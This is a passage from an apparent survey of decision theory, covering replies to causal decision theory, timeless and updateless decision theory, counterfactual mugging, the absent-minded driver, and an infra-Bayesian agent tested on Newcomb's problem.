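The first step holds because if H and D were both true, your hand would be up, so if it is down and H is true, D must be false. The second step is the condition for endorsing D to score higher than denying it. The last step holds because if D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900, together with D, guaranteed that you would, so H is more probable if you suppose your hand is up. If M is large enough compared with T, raising your hand is better in the second problem too, contrary to Two-box.

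For example, if D has probability 0.9 on both suppositions, then H has probability at least 0.9 with your hand up and at most 0.1 with it down. If you raise your hand, you lose T and gain at least 0.8M.

On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, the distant past would have been different if you had acted differently, which gives a reason to reject Two-box. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson reject Two-box without adopting that account. According to Elga, their theory leaves out combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses that are inconsistent with the laws. In Ahmed's bet on the past, this removes the $10 prize and the $10 loss, so you compare losing $1 with winning $1 and keep your arm down. Sandgren and Williamson don't mean this theory to handle bets on the laws by itself. They combine it with strategies that reject Suppositional, such as using counterfactuals about impossible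 worlds.

Kment also rejects Two-box. On his principle, you should hold fixed every fact your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If determinism is true, those facts are compatible with only one of your options, so he evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. It follows that you should use the evidential formula on the assumption that unaffected facts determine your choice, use the causal formula on the assumption that they don't, and take a weighted average of the results.

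This is a natural way to avoid giving weight to impossible outcomes, but it gives up much of what causal theorists wanted to keep. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 99% accurate for either choice, taking one box is better if the deterministic case gets more than about 1/980 of the weight, the same threshold as for someone unsure whether her choice is an intervention. Kment accepts that his theory conflicts with the usual dominance principle and argues for a restricted version. He doesn't claim to solve Egan's problem, which he thinks reveals a different fault in causal decision theory.

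Joyce responded to Ahmed by arguing that if D is true, you aren't really facing a decision, because one of your options is impossible. Someone who is certain of determinism would then seem to get no advice about Ahmed's first bet, even though one option wins her $1 and the other loses her $1.

### Fusco's changing credences

Elga's proof assumes that an agent who begins both problems with the same credences still has the same credences in both when acting. Fusco rejects this assumption, but she doesn't reject Bet or Two-box, and she keeps the causal way of scoring acts.

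She illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. The resident is 75% confident that a very good predictor expects her to stay. In the first problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted Secaucus. Staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. The resident leans towards staying, which raises her credence that the money is in Hoboken, and by Skyrms's rule she ends up sure that she will stay. (Fusco would also permit her to go to Secaucus, because once she was nearly there, she would expect to find $15.)

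In the second problem, the predictor has put $20 in the resident's bank account if she predicted Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, so the resident should go to Secaucus. As she does, her credence that the predictor expected her to stay falls towards zero. She starts both problems with the same credences but acts on very different ones in each. Fusco argues that the same can happen in Elga's two problems, because the prizes affect what you expect to do, and therefore what you think D predicts.

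One might object that a person could face both problems at once. In New Jersey, the combined payoffs are:

| | She predicted Hoboken | She predicted Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither option dominates the other, so a causal theorist isn't committed to either in advance. Fusco makes the same point about Elga's problems. If endorsing D correctly is worth more than T, keeping your hand down no longer dominates raising it.

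This answer works in the New Jersey case, where nobody bets on the laws of nature. On Lewis's small-miracle account, denying a theory beats affirming it by the same amount however likely you think you are to affirm it, so changing your expectations about your own act can't give the right answer. On Dorr's account, affirming D is better, but then H depends on your choice in the second problem, and Two-box fails. Fusco says her theory needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the options' scores depend on this when the payoffs depend on the past or the laws.

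Elga also mentions a theory that holds the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. This would give both of the verdicts he wants, but it would need a rule for choosing what to hold fixed, especially in problems that combine the two. He doesn't think the rule is obvious.

### News from the future

Another difficulty arises if you can learn about the outcome of your choice before you make it, for instance from a time traveler or a crystal ball. Lewis wrote in 1981 that he had no firm views about such cases and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". His own work on chance made them hard to ignore. He held that if you know a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be one half, unless you also have evidence about how it will land, in which case you should follow that evidence.

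In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues that this advice conflicts with Lewis's causal decision theory. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you bet on heads and win, or $50 if you bet on tails and win. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet and about half the time when you don't.

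| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value using the chances | Value using Satan's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 | $25 | $49.50 |

If you have to bet, Satan's evidence gives you an unconditional credence of 0.99 in tails, so Lewis can tell you to bet on tails. If you can decline to bet, the evidence gives you only a credence in tails *conditional on betting*, and Lewis's formula doesn't use credences conditional on your act. Price concludes that the formula then uses the fair chances and favors heads. Being allowed to decline a free bet would be an odd reason to switch from tails to heads.

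A causal theorist can weaken this argument by taking into account her credence b that she will bet. Her unconditional credence in tails is then 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). Betting on tails is better when this exceeds 2/3, that is, when b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be almost certain that she will make it, so she will choose tails in both versions.

Price also describes a Newcomb problem with a coin in place of the predictor. Box 2 will hold a million tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails tonight. Satan says the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. Price thinks you should take one box, both here and in the original Newcomb problem.

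Price proposes more broadly that causal beliefs should follow the evidence as it looks to the person choosing. On this view, B causally depends on A if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence about B. The contents of box 2 then causally depend on your choice even if the predictor filled it yesterday, so causal decision theory recommends taking only that box. Price uses the tickle defense to argue that the gene doesn't causally depend on smoking in the smoking lesion problem, so his account depends on smokers knowing their own desires.

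Price expected critics to call this a verbal trick. He replies that if we prefer to keep a notion of causation that can differ from the evidence, then the rational choice should follow the evidence. Two-boxers deny that. They could accept his definition, use another word for the influence that a choice can't have on a box filled yesterday, and repeat the dominance argument using that word.

### Gallow's reply

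Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory. In one of his examples, two gifts are under a Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and a reliable oracle tells you that the gift you put it on holds the toy. Putting it on your own gift would be good news. Hitchcock's theory recommends doing so, because under that theory you first suppose the act and only then update on what the oracle said.

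Gallow says you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker doesn't change what is inside. Suppose your sister has the sticker instead and pays $90 to put it on her own gift. If you could see into both gifts, you would know she was wasting her money, whatever they held. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so people who reject it there will reject it here too.

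In another example, you may bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle says it will land tails. If the outcome of betting depends only on the chances, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 whatever the oracle says, so you should bet. That is terrible advice, but Gallow blames it on a bad account of what would happen if you bet. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people naturally say that you would have won, not that you would have had a 50% chance of winning. Your bet doesn't affect the coin, so when you consider betting, you should suppose that the coin lands as it actually does. Betting is then worth −$50.

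Foreknowledge is more troublesome when your choice does affect what the oracle foresees. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times out of three, or a white one, which lands tails two times out of three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you win and lose nothing. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails.

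It is tempting to think that you should obviously flip the white coin. But if you do, the oracle's news was about that coin and told you nothing about the black one. Flipping the black coin would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30. If you flip the black coin, on the other hand, you lose $90. With credence b that you will flip it,

U(black) = −90b + 30(1 − b) = 30 − 120b

and U(white) is 0. The formula favors the black coin when b is below 0.25 and the white coin when b is above it. This is the same instability as in Death in Damascus.

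Foreknowledge can also make a choice reinforce itself. A poor man can spend his life savings on armor before a battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armor and 10% without it, and the oracle says he will survive. If he expects to buy the armor, he should think it will probably save his life, but if he expects not to, he should think it would be a waste of money. In Gallow's version, life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1. Buying scores higher when he is more than 20% confident that he will buy, and not buying scores higher when he is less than 20% confident.

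These examples support Gallow's claim that the problems aren't new, but not the stronger claim that causal decision theory handles them well, which he doesn't make. He also has a good objection to Stern's proposal to hold foreknowledge fixed while supposing each act. Suppose the oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes, and you can take either $1 or $100. Stern's proposal gives both options the same value, because it holds the prediction fixed even when you suppose taking the $1, which would make the prediction false.

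### The theory or its counterfactuals?

The bet against the oracle's coin is a problem only for the view that what would happen if you acted depends entirely on the chances, and causal theorists can give up that view. Ahmed's bets are a problem for accounts of counterfactuals that hold the past fixed and let the laws vary, while Kment's variation is a problem for accounts that do the reverse. Elga's pair of problems affects every causal theory that evaluates acts by supposing them in the same way in both problems. Such a theory must either turn down a sensible bet on the laws or give up the dominance argument about the past.

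Death in Damascus, Egan's button and the seller's boxes count against causal theories more generally, because they don't depend on these disputes about counterfactuals. Causal theorists agree that the agent's choice wouldn't change Death's book, Paul's character or the contents of the boxes. Their formulas all use the agent's present credences about those things, and her choice is evidence that those credences are wrong.

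## 2009–2010: timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory keeps causal graphs and interventions, but the agent intervenes on the output of the abstract computation that produces her act instead of on the physical act itself. This output also affects anything else that runs the same computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence, sketched the theory on LessWrong in 2009 and wrote it up as a paper in 2010. The theory was the first proposal to put a logical fact into a causal graph, but two earlier writers had argued for similar choices.

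### Hofstadter and Drescher

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column that people who know they reason alike should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He called this *superrationality*, and reprinted the columns in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The players face the same problem, and all of them know that they are equally rational.
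2. If the problem has a rational answer, they will all find it, so they will all choose the same thing.
3. Everybody does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
4. Therefore the rational answer is to cooperate.

Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends. Each made one choice, which counted against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. They would have got $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected.

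The result doesn't refute Hofstadter, because his argument covers only players who know that they reason alike. The weak point in his argument is step 4. A causal theorist can agree that rational players all make the same choice but say that they all defect, because defecting is better for each player whatever the others do. Hofstadter needed a reason to compare universal cooperation with universal defection when no player's choice causes anyone else's.

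In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher, whose snapshot of the universe posed a problem for Fisher's critical point, treated a person as a mechanism in a deterministic world, whose choice is settled in advance but still results from comparing her options. He argued that an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, so you have a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem for the sake of the million, or to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for the sake of the other player's cooperation.

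But smoking is correlated with having the bad gene, and nobody should quit in order not to have it. Drescher's idea therefore needs a rule for which links between an action and other facts should count in a choice. He proposed a "metacircular" decision theory in August 2009. Yudkowsky's reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, begins with an agent that chooses whichever action implies the facts it most prefers. To work out what an action implies, the agent must know what to hold fixed, and Yudkowsky's theory uses a causal graph to determine this.

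Other people were looking for a theory under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged in 2007 about a procedure with both results and credited the procedure to Joshua Von Korff.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explained his main idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (August 2009), after Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, asked why he hadn't said earlier that the theory was mostly about *logical uncertainty*. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, such as what 123 times 456 equals before you have worked it out.

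Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact physical state in which each one starts, but you are evenly divided between 56,088 and 56,086 as the answer. The causal Markov condition implies that once you know all the causes of the two displays, and have seen none of their effects, the displays are uncorrelated. You would then have to assign a probability of one half to the calculators showing different numbers. This is absurd, because if you heard that the Mars calculator showed 56,088, you would conclude that the one on Venus did too.

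If somebody on Earth had put matching cards in two envelopes and posted one to each planet, opening one would also tell you about the other. In that case, the common cause is a past event that you don't know about. With the calculators, you know everything relevant about the physical past and are ignorant only of the product. Yudkowsky therefore gives the product its own node:

- output of 123 × 456 → display on Mars
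- output of 123 × 456 → display on Venus

Statistically, the new node behaves like any other common cause. Suppose three calculators each have a 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, your credence in 56,088 should rise from 0.5 to 0.99, just as it would if three equally fallible witnesses had reported on an ordinary event.

### Setting the output

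A person making a decision is also carrying out a computation whose output she doesn't yet know. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), therefore represents her as such a computation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the ordinary causal graph of the problem.
2. Fill in what you know about the starting state of your own decision process, including your desires and your evidence. This screens off things like genes and upbringing, which helped to make you the person who faces this choice.
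3. Add a node L for the unknown output of your computation, with an arrow to every physical process that runs it or depends on it.
4. For each possible output a, set L to a and follow the arrows to find the expected utility.
5. Choose the output with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, the score of an output is

T(a) = sum over outcomes O of P(O given do(L = a)) · u(O)

The causal formula would have do(act = a) instead. Yudkowsky's short version is "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

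This is circular in a sense, because working out T is part of the computation whose output is L. Yudkowsky says that a device from Gödel's work in logic, which lets a formula refer to itself, handles the self-reference. The agent also avoids an endless regress, because she doesn't need to predict her output before choosing it. She supposes each output in turn and compares the results. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal statement.

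### The twin, the boxes and the gene

The three standard problems differ in where the arrows from L go:

| Problem | Arrows from L | Better output |
|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | L → your act; L → your twin's act | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | L → your act; L → prediction → contents of box 2 | one box |
| Smoking lesion | L → smoking | smoke |

If your twin runs exactly your computation, setting L to "cooperate" makes both of you cooperate, which is worth 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both of you defect, which is worth 1. The payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator is irrelevant because no setting of L produces it. You compare universal cooperation with universal defection because one node controls both acts, a reason missing from Hofstadter's argument.

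Suppose you have credence r that the other player runs your computation, and you think that otherwise her choice has nothing to do with L. By cooperating, you gain 1 if she runs it and lose 1 if she doesn't, so you should cooperate when r is above one half. Correlation alone doesn't justify cooperating. If you and she chose alike 90% of the time only because you grew up in the same town, and L had no arrow to her act, you should defect. The evidential formula would favor cooperating, unless you knew enough about yourself to screen off the town.

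In the comments on his 2009 post, Yudkowsky said he thought you couldn't break the link between your choice and the choices of others who share your computation by basing yours on some random quirk. Deciding to use a quirk is itself an output of that computation, so everybody who shares it will try the same thing.

In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor works out your computation's output with 99% accuracy, setting L to "one box" is worth 990,000 and setting it to "both boxes" is worth 11,000. Spohn's graph gave the same figures, but his common cause was a decision in the agent's mind, which had to come before the prediction. L has no date, just as the product 123 × 456 has none, so it doesn't matter if you first heard of the problem in front of the boxes, or if the predictor worked from a snapshot of the universe taken before you were born. You also don't need to wonder, as Neal does, whether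 you are a conscious simulation, because a simulation without any experiences still runs the computation.

Timeless decision theory's answer is less clear for Neal's other predictor, who sorts townspeople by their church or library records. She doesn't run your computation, which suggests taking both boxes. But her records describe what your neighbors chose, and if some of them reasoned as you do, L might have arrows to their choices and so to her prediction. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* admits that the theory has no complete method for drawing graphs when computations are "uncertainly correlated", or when one computation reasons about another without simulating it. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher also starts from the rule about computations that depend on yours.

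In the smoking lesion problem, the gene can influence your cravings, and through them which computation you run and on what inputs. L has no arrow to the gene, because the gene doesn't run the computation and wasn't assigned by predicting its output. Setting L therefore leaves your credence in the gene unchanged, and smoking scores higher, as it does under the causal formula. Step 2 borrows the idea behind the tickle defense, but the theory doesn't require you to have complete self-knowledge, because intervening on L also cuts any arrow into L from an influence you have overlooked.

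Yudkowsky's paper uses chewing gum instead of cigarettes. A gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes its carriers chew gum, which gives some protection:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose half the population has the gene, and 90% of carriers but 10% of non-carriers chew. Then 81% of chewers die, compared with 20% of non-chewers. But someone who doesn't know whether she has the gene has a 48.5% chance of dying if she sets L to "chew" and a 55% chance if she sets it to "don't chew".

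If a geneticist had simulated your reasoning before you were conceived, and given you the gene only if the simulation ended in a choice to chew gum, an arrow *would* run from L to the gene. You should then not chew the gum, because the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the gene in place of the money.

### What stays causal

Everything downstream of L works as it does in causal decision theory. The prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, and no arrow runs from your hand to the box. If you output "one box" and then a muscle spasm made you grab both, you would get the million and the extra $1,000.

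The arrows out of L are different. No signal travels from the product of two numbers to a calculator, and nobody can change the product to see what the display does, as you can push a barometer's needle. Yudkowsky needs do(L = a) to make sense even for outputs that the computation doesn't have and mathematically couldn't have. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the theory's successor, which faces the same difficulty.

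A causal theorist can accept the new node as a convenient way to record a correlation and still deny that she controls it, just as someone who types 123 × 456 into a calculator learns the product but doesn't decide it. Drawing on his view of free will, Yudkowsky answers that upbringing and genes settle which person makes the decision, but what that person decides is up to her, because her deliberating *is* the computation. On this view, L is as much up to her as anything can be in a deterministic world. The causal theorist can reply that the physical act is equally up to her and is the only thing she can use to change the world around her, so they still disagree about what a person decides.

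Yudkowsky also argues that treating an act as an ordinary intervention leads to bad predictions. If half of all people take one box, someone who takes both and treats her act as an intervention may still believe she has an even chance of finding the million, when box 2 is probably empty. But causal theorists can avoid this mistake by lowering their credence in the million once they know they are taking both, and their formula will still rank taking both first.

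### Would an agent keep the theory?

Yudkowsky's more general argument concerns agents that can rewrite their own decision procedure, as an artificial agent might. Causal theorists already accept that you should commit to taking one box before the prediction if you can, and such an agent could do so by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky calls a theory *reflectively consistent* on a class of problems if an agent that follows it would have no reason to replace it for those problems. He claims that timeless decision theory is reflectively consistent on all problems where an agent's algorithm affects its payoff only by determining the type of decision it makes. He thinks a causal agent would rewrite itself to follow a "crippled and inelegant" version of timeless decision theory. The rewritten agent would presumably still take both boxes if the prediction came before the rewriting.

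The comments on the 2009 post contain a counterexample to any broader claim. In it, you design an AI to join two others that follow timeless decision theory and can't change themselves. Those two learn your AI's program, and then two of the three AIs play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they have. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

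Suppose you submit an AI that follows causal decision theory and so defects. Each of the other two AIs is equally likely to face its double or your AI. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and your AI gets 6. If you instead submit an AI that follows timeless decision theory, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory should therefore submit the AI that defects.

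Yudkowsky replied that this game falls outside the class he had in mind, because the other AIs respond to how your AI decides and not just to what it decides. He also wondered whether the other AIs might refuse to cooperate if you submitted a defector, which would leave you with 1 instead of 5 and no reason to submit it. But this refusal amounts to a threat, and the theory doesn't determine which side gets to commit first. Yudkowsky listed that as an open problem. The counterexample doesn't affect his verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the twins, but it shows that he could not claim reflective consistency for games in which agents read each other's programs.

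### Where the theory stops

Yudkowsky included Parfit's desert among the problems his theory solves. The driver's judgment depends on what your computation will output once you are home, so her decision to rescue you is downstream of L, and "pay" is the better output. This reasoning works only if you let the rescue vary with L, even though the rescue has already happened when you choose.

A coin toss, however, is not downstream of L. Once an agent following the theory has seen how a coin landed, it holds that fact fixed and ignores what its decision would have brought about if the coin had landed the other way. It therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying would have benefited it only if the coin had landed differently. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy,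 Rob Bensinger gives that refusal as the reason later theories superseded timeless decision theory. Abram Demski adds that the theory already had the idea of controlling all one's instances but lacked updatelessness.

Wei Dai had begun work on a replacement theory before Yudkowsky's paper appeared. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so in August 2009 he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first version of what became updateless decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) later identified two ideas for further work: choosing whole policies, and making sense of counterfactuals about logical facts.

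## 2009–2026: updateless decision theory

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, the problem in which an agent that follows timeless decision theory refuses to pay. An agent that follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory pays. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and an updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by the credences it held before its present observation.

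### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, LessWrong's usual name for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega is now asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 if the coin landed tails. You had never heard of this deal until now, and you will never meet Omega again.

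| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you had known about the deal before the toss, you would have wanted to commit yourself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. But you didn't know, and paying now would lose you $100 without causing anything good. Paying isn't evidence of anything good either, because you already know that the coin landed tails, so the evidential formula also favors refusing.

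In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, you have already been rescued when you have to pay. In Nesov's problem, you would have received the reward only if the coin had landed differently. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of any other worlds quantum mechanics might provide, to rule out the consolation that another version of you collects the $10,000.

A comment on his post gives a more ordinary case. While you are out, a lottery van stops at your house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each. One of them wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't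 have repaid him. You have no friendship with Omega to protect, and its reward depends entirely on whether you would pay.

### Boxes you can see into

A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes raises the same difficulty. Box 1 holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in box 2 if it predicts that you would take only box 2 on seeing the million there. Suppose you see the million. Taking both boxes will certainly get you $1,000 more than taking only box 2, so it is the right choice under both the causal and evidential formulas. Schwarz also defends taking both in *On Functional Decision Theory*, although he grants that nearly everybody who takes one box gets the million and most people who take both get $1,000.

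The comparison changes if you score policies by the credences you had before you looked. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate:

- Take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both whatever you see: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million. A stricter predictor might fill box 2 only for people who would take only box 2 whatever they saw. The best policy is then to take only box 2, even when it is empty, and this policy is worth $990,000.

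### Programs instead of graphs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the agent as a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. A possible world is another program, which may run S as one of its parts. The agent starts with a weight for each world program and a utility for each way the program might run. When it receives X, it does the following:

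1. Suppose that S returns some output Y on input X.
2. Work out how each world program would then run.
3. Average the utilities of the results, using the original weights.
4. Repeat this for every possible output, and return the one with the highest average.

In symbols, where E is a list of complete histories, one for each world program, the score of an output is

score(Y) = sum over E of P(E, supposing that S returns Y on X) · U(E)

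If S outputs Y on input X, an immediate consequence is that any program that runs S on X will receive Y. Other consequences are logical. For example, if a predictor uses different code that always gives the same answer as S, its answer must also be Y, even though it never runs S.

Dai's agent doesn't need a causal graph like Yudkowsky's, with arrows from the agent's output to everything that depends on it. The dependencies follow from the world programs, much as 56,088 follows from 123 × 456. But an agent usually can't complete such calculations, so it needs a way to estimate their results. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the credences. How to build it is one of two large problems he left open, and it includes much of what the arrows in Yudkowsky's graphs were supposed to provide. The other is how to turn preferences about the physical world into preferences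 about programs.

Counterfactual mugging becomes a short world program that starts the agent with $100. On tails, the program runs S and subtracts $100 if S pays. On heads, it runs the predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that S would pay on tails. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The agent knows that its input is "tails", but it still gives the heads run half the weight, because what happens there depends on what S returns on "tails". The predictor needn't be very good, since paying is better as long as paying raises the probability of a favorable prediction by more than one percentage point.

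Dai uses an urn to show that an agent that never updates its weights can still learn. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the color drawn. Suppose the first ball is red. S's output on the input "red" affects the score only in runs that began with a red ball, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as if the agent had conditioned on the first draw.

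Runs that began with a white ball don't affect the choice, because nothing in them depends on what S returns on "red". The heads run in counterfactual mugging does affect it, because that run contains a prediction of what the agent would do on tails. So an updateless agent acts differently from an agent that learns in the ordinary way only when its output affects situations that its observations have ruled out.

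### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010, Dai reported a fault in his theory. In his example, Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10. Either way, the options are equally good, so copy 1 might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

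Dai's repair was to have the agent set its input aside, find the best complete policy, and only then look up what that policy prescribes for the input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy, and M(f, E) is the agent's credence that the histories in E would result if it implemented f. The copies have four policies to compare:

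| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, and each carries out its part of the same policy.

As a reader objected, the 2009 theory would also work if the agent's mathematical intuition linked A on input 1 with B on input 2, but then whoever built the agent would have had to solve the problem beforehand and put the solution in. The repair finds the solution by comparing policies. This can take a lot of computation, since two acts and 20 possible observations give 1,048,576 policies. The repair also relies on the copies having the same program and preferences. Dai suspected that for agents who want different things, logical links between their choices might never be enough to determine a fair outcome.

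### The absent-minded driver

The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle in 1997 in which planning ahead seems to conflict with choosing on the spot, although nobody predicts anything. A man is driving home from a bar at night. The first exit leads to a dangerous neighborhood, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. All he can choose is a probability p of continuing whenever he comes to an exit. Before he sets out, this is worth

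(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The best p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always taking the exit is worth 0.

When he reaches an exit, he may doubt this plan. He is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so his credence that he is at the first is 0.6. Continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p² from the first exit and 4 − 3p from the second. The weighted average is 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p², which is highest when p is 1/3. But a driver who used 1/3 at every exit would average only 1. If he updated his credences to fit each new probability and kept recalculating, he would settle on 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. An updateless driver keeps to the original plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

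The mistake may lie in the driver's second calculation rather than in choosing on the spot. He treats p as a choice about both exits when he is at the first, and then counts the choice at the second exit again. A causal decision theorist would have him consider only what to do now, expecting to continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

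In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a plan that passes this test a "CDT equilibrium". The best plan always passes, but a much worse one may pass too. For example, a forgetful person might face the same choice twice and get 10 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times and 0 otherwise. Always choosing B passes, because switching once would get her nothing. Somebody who compared whole policies would choose A both times.

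Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as problems grow. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 test problems, some about agents that can't tell whether they are in a simulation. A commercial program that searches for the best plan failed on all but tiny problems. They had more success looking for CDT equilibria, especially with *regret matching*, which favors acts that would have done better in earlier rounds. It was often orders of magnitude faster than standard methods, and its plans were at least as good. In large problems, an agent may therefore have to settle for a plan that it can't improve by changing a single choice, even if a better plan exists.

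### A program that takes one box

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested a policy-choosing program on Newcomb's problem (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They built it on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

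The theory treats observations much as Dai's does. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent still includes that part's expected value in its calculation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would still count the paying policy's expected gain of 0.5 × 10,000 after the coin had landed tails, and this outweighs the expected loss of 0.5 × 100.

The experiment used smaller prizes. Box 1 held $1, and box 2 held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and nothing otherwise. The agent's policy was a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy a read this policy and predicted one box with probability

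q = p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)

The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor predicts one box, and another 1 whenever it takes both. Its expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10a + p(20a − 11)

Raising p helps when 20a > 11, or a > 0.55. The formula for Newcomb's threshold, 1/2 + K/(2M), gives the same figure with K = 1 and M = 10. If the predictor is 90% accurate, always taking one box is worth 9 and always taking both is worth 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above the threshold and both below it.

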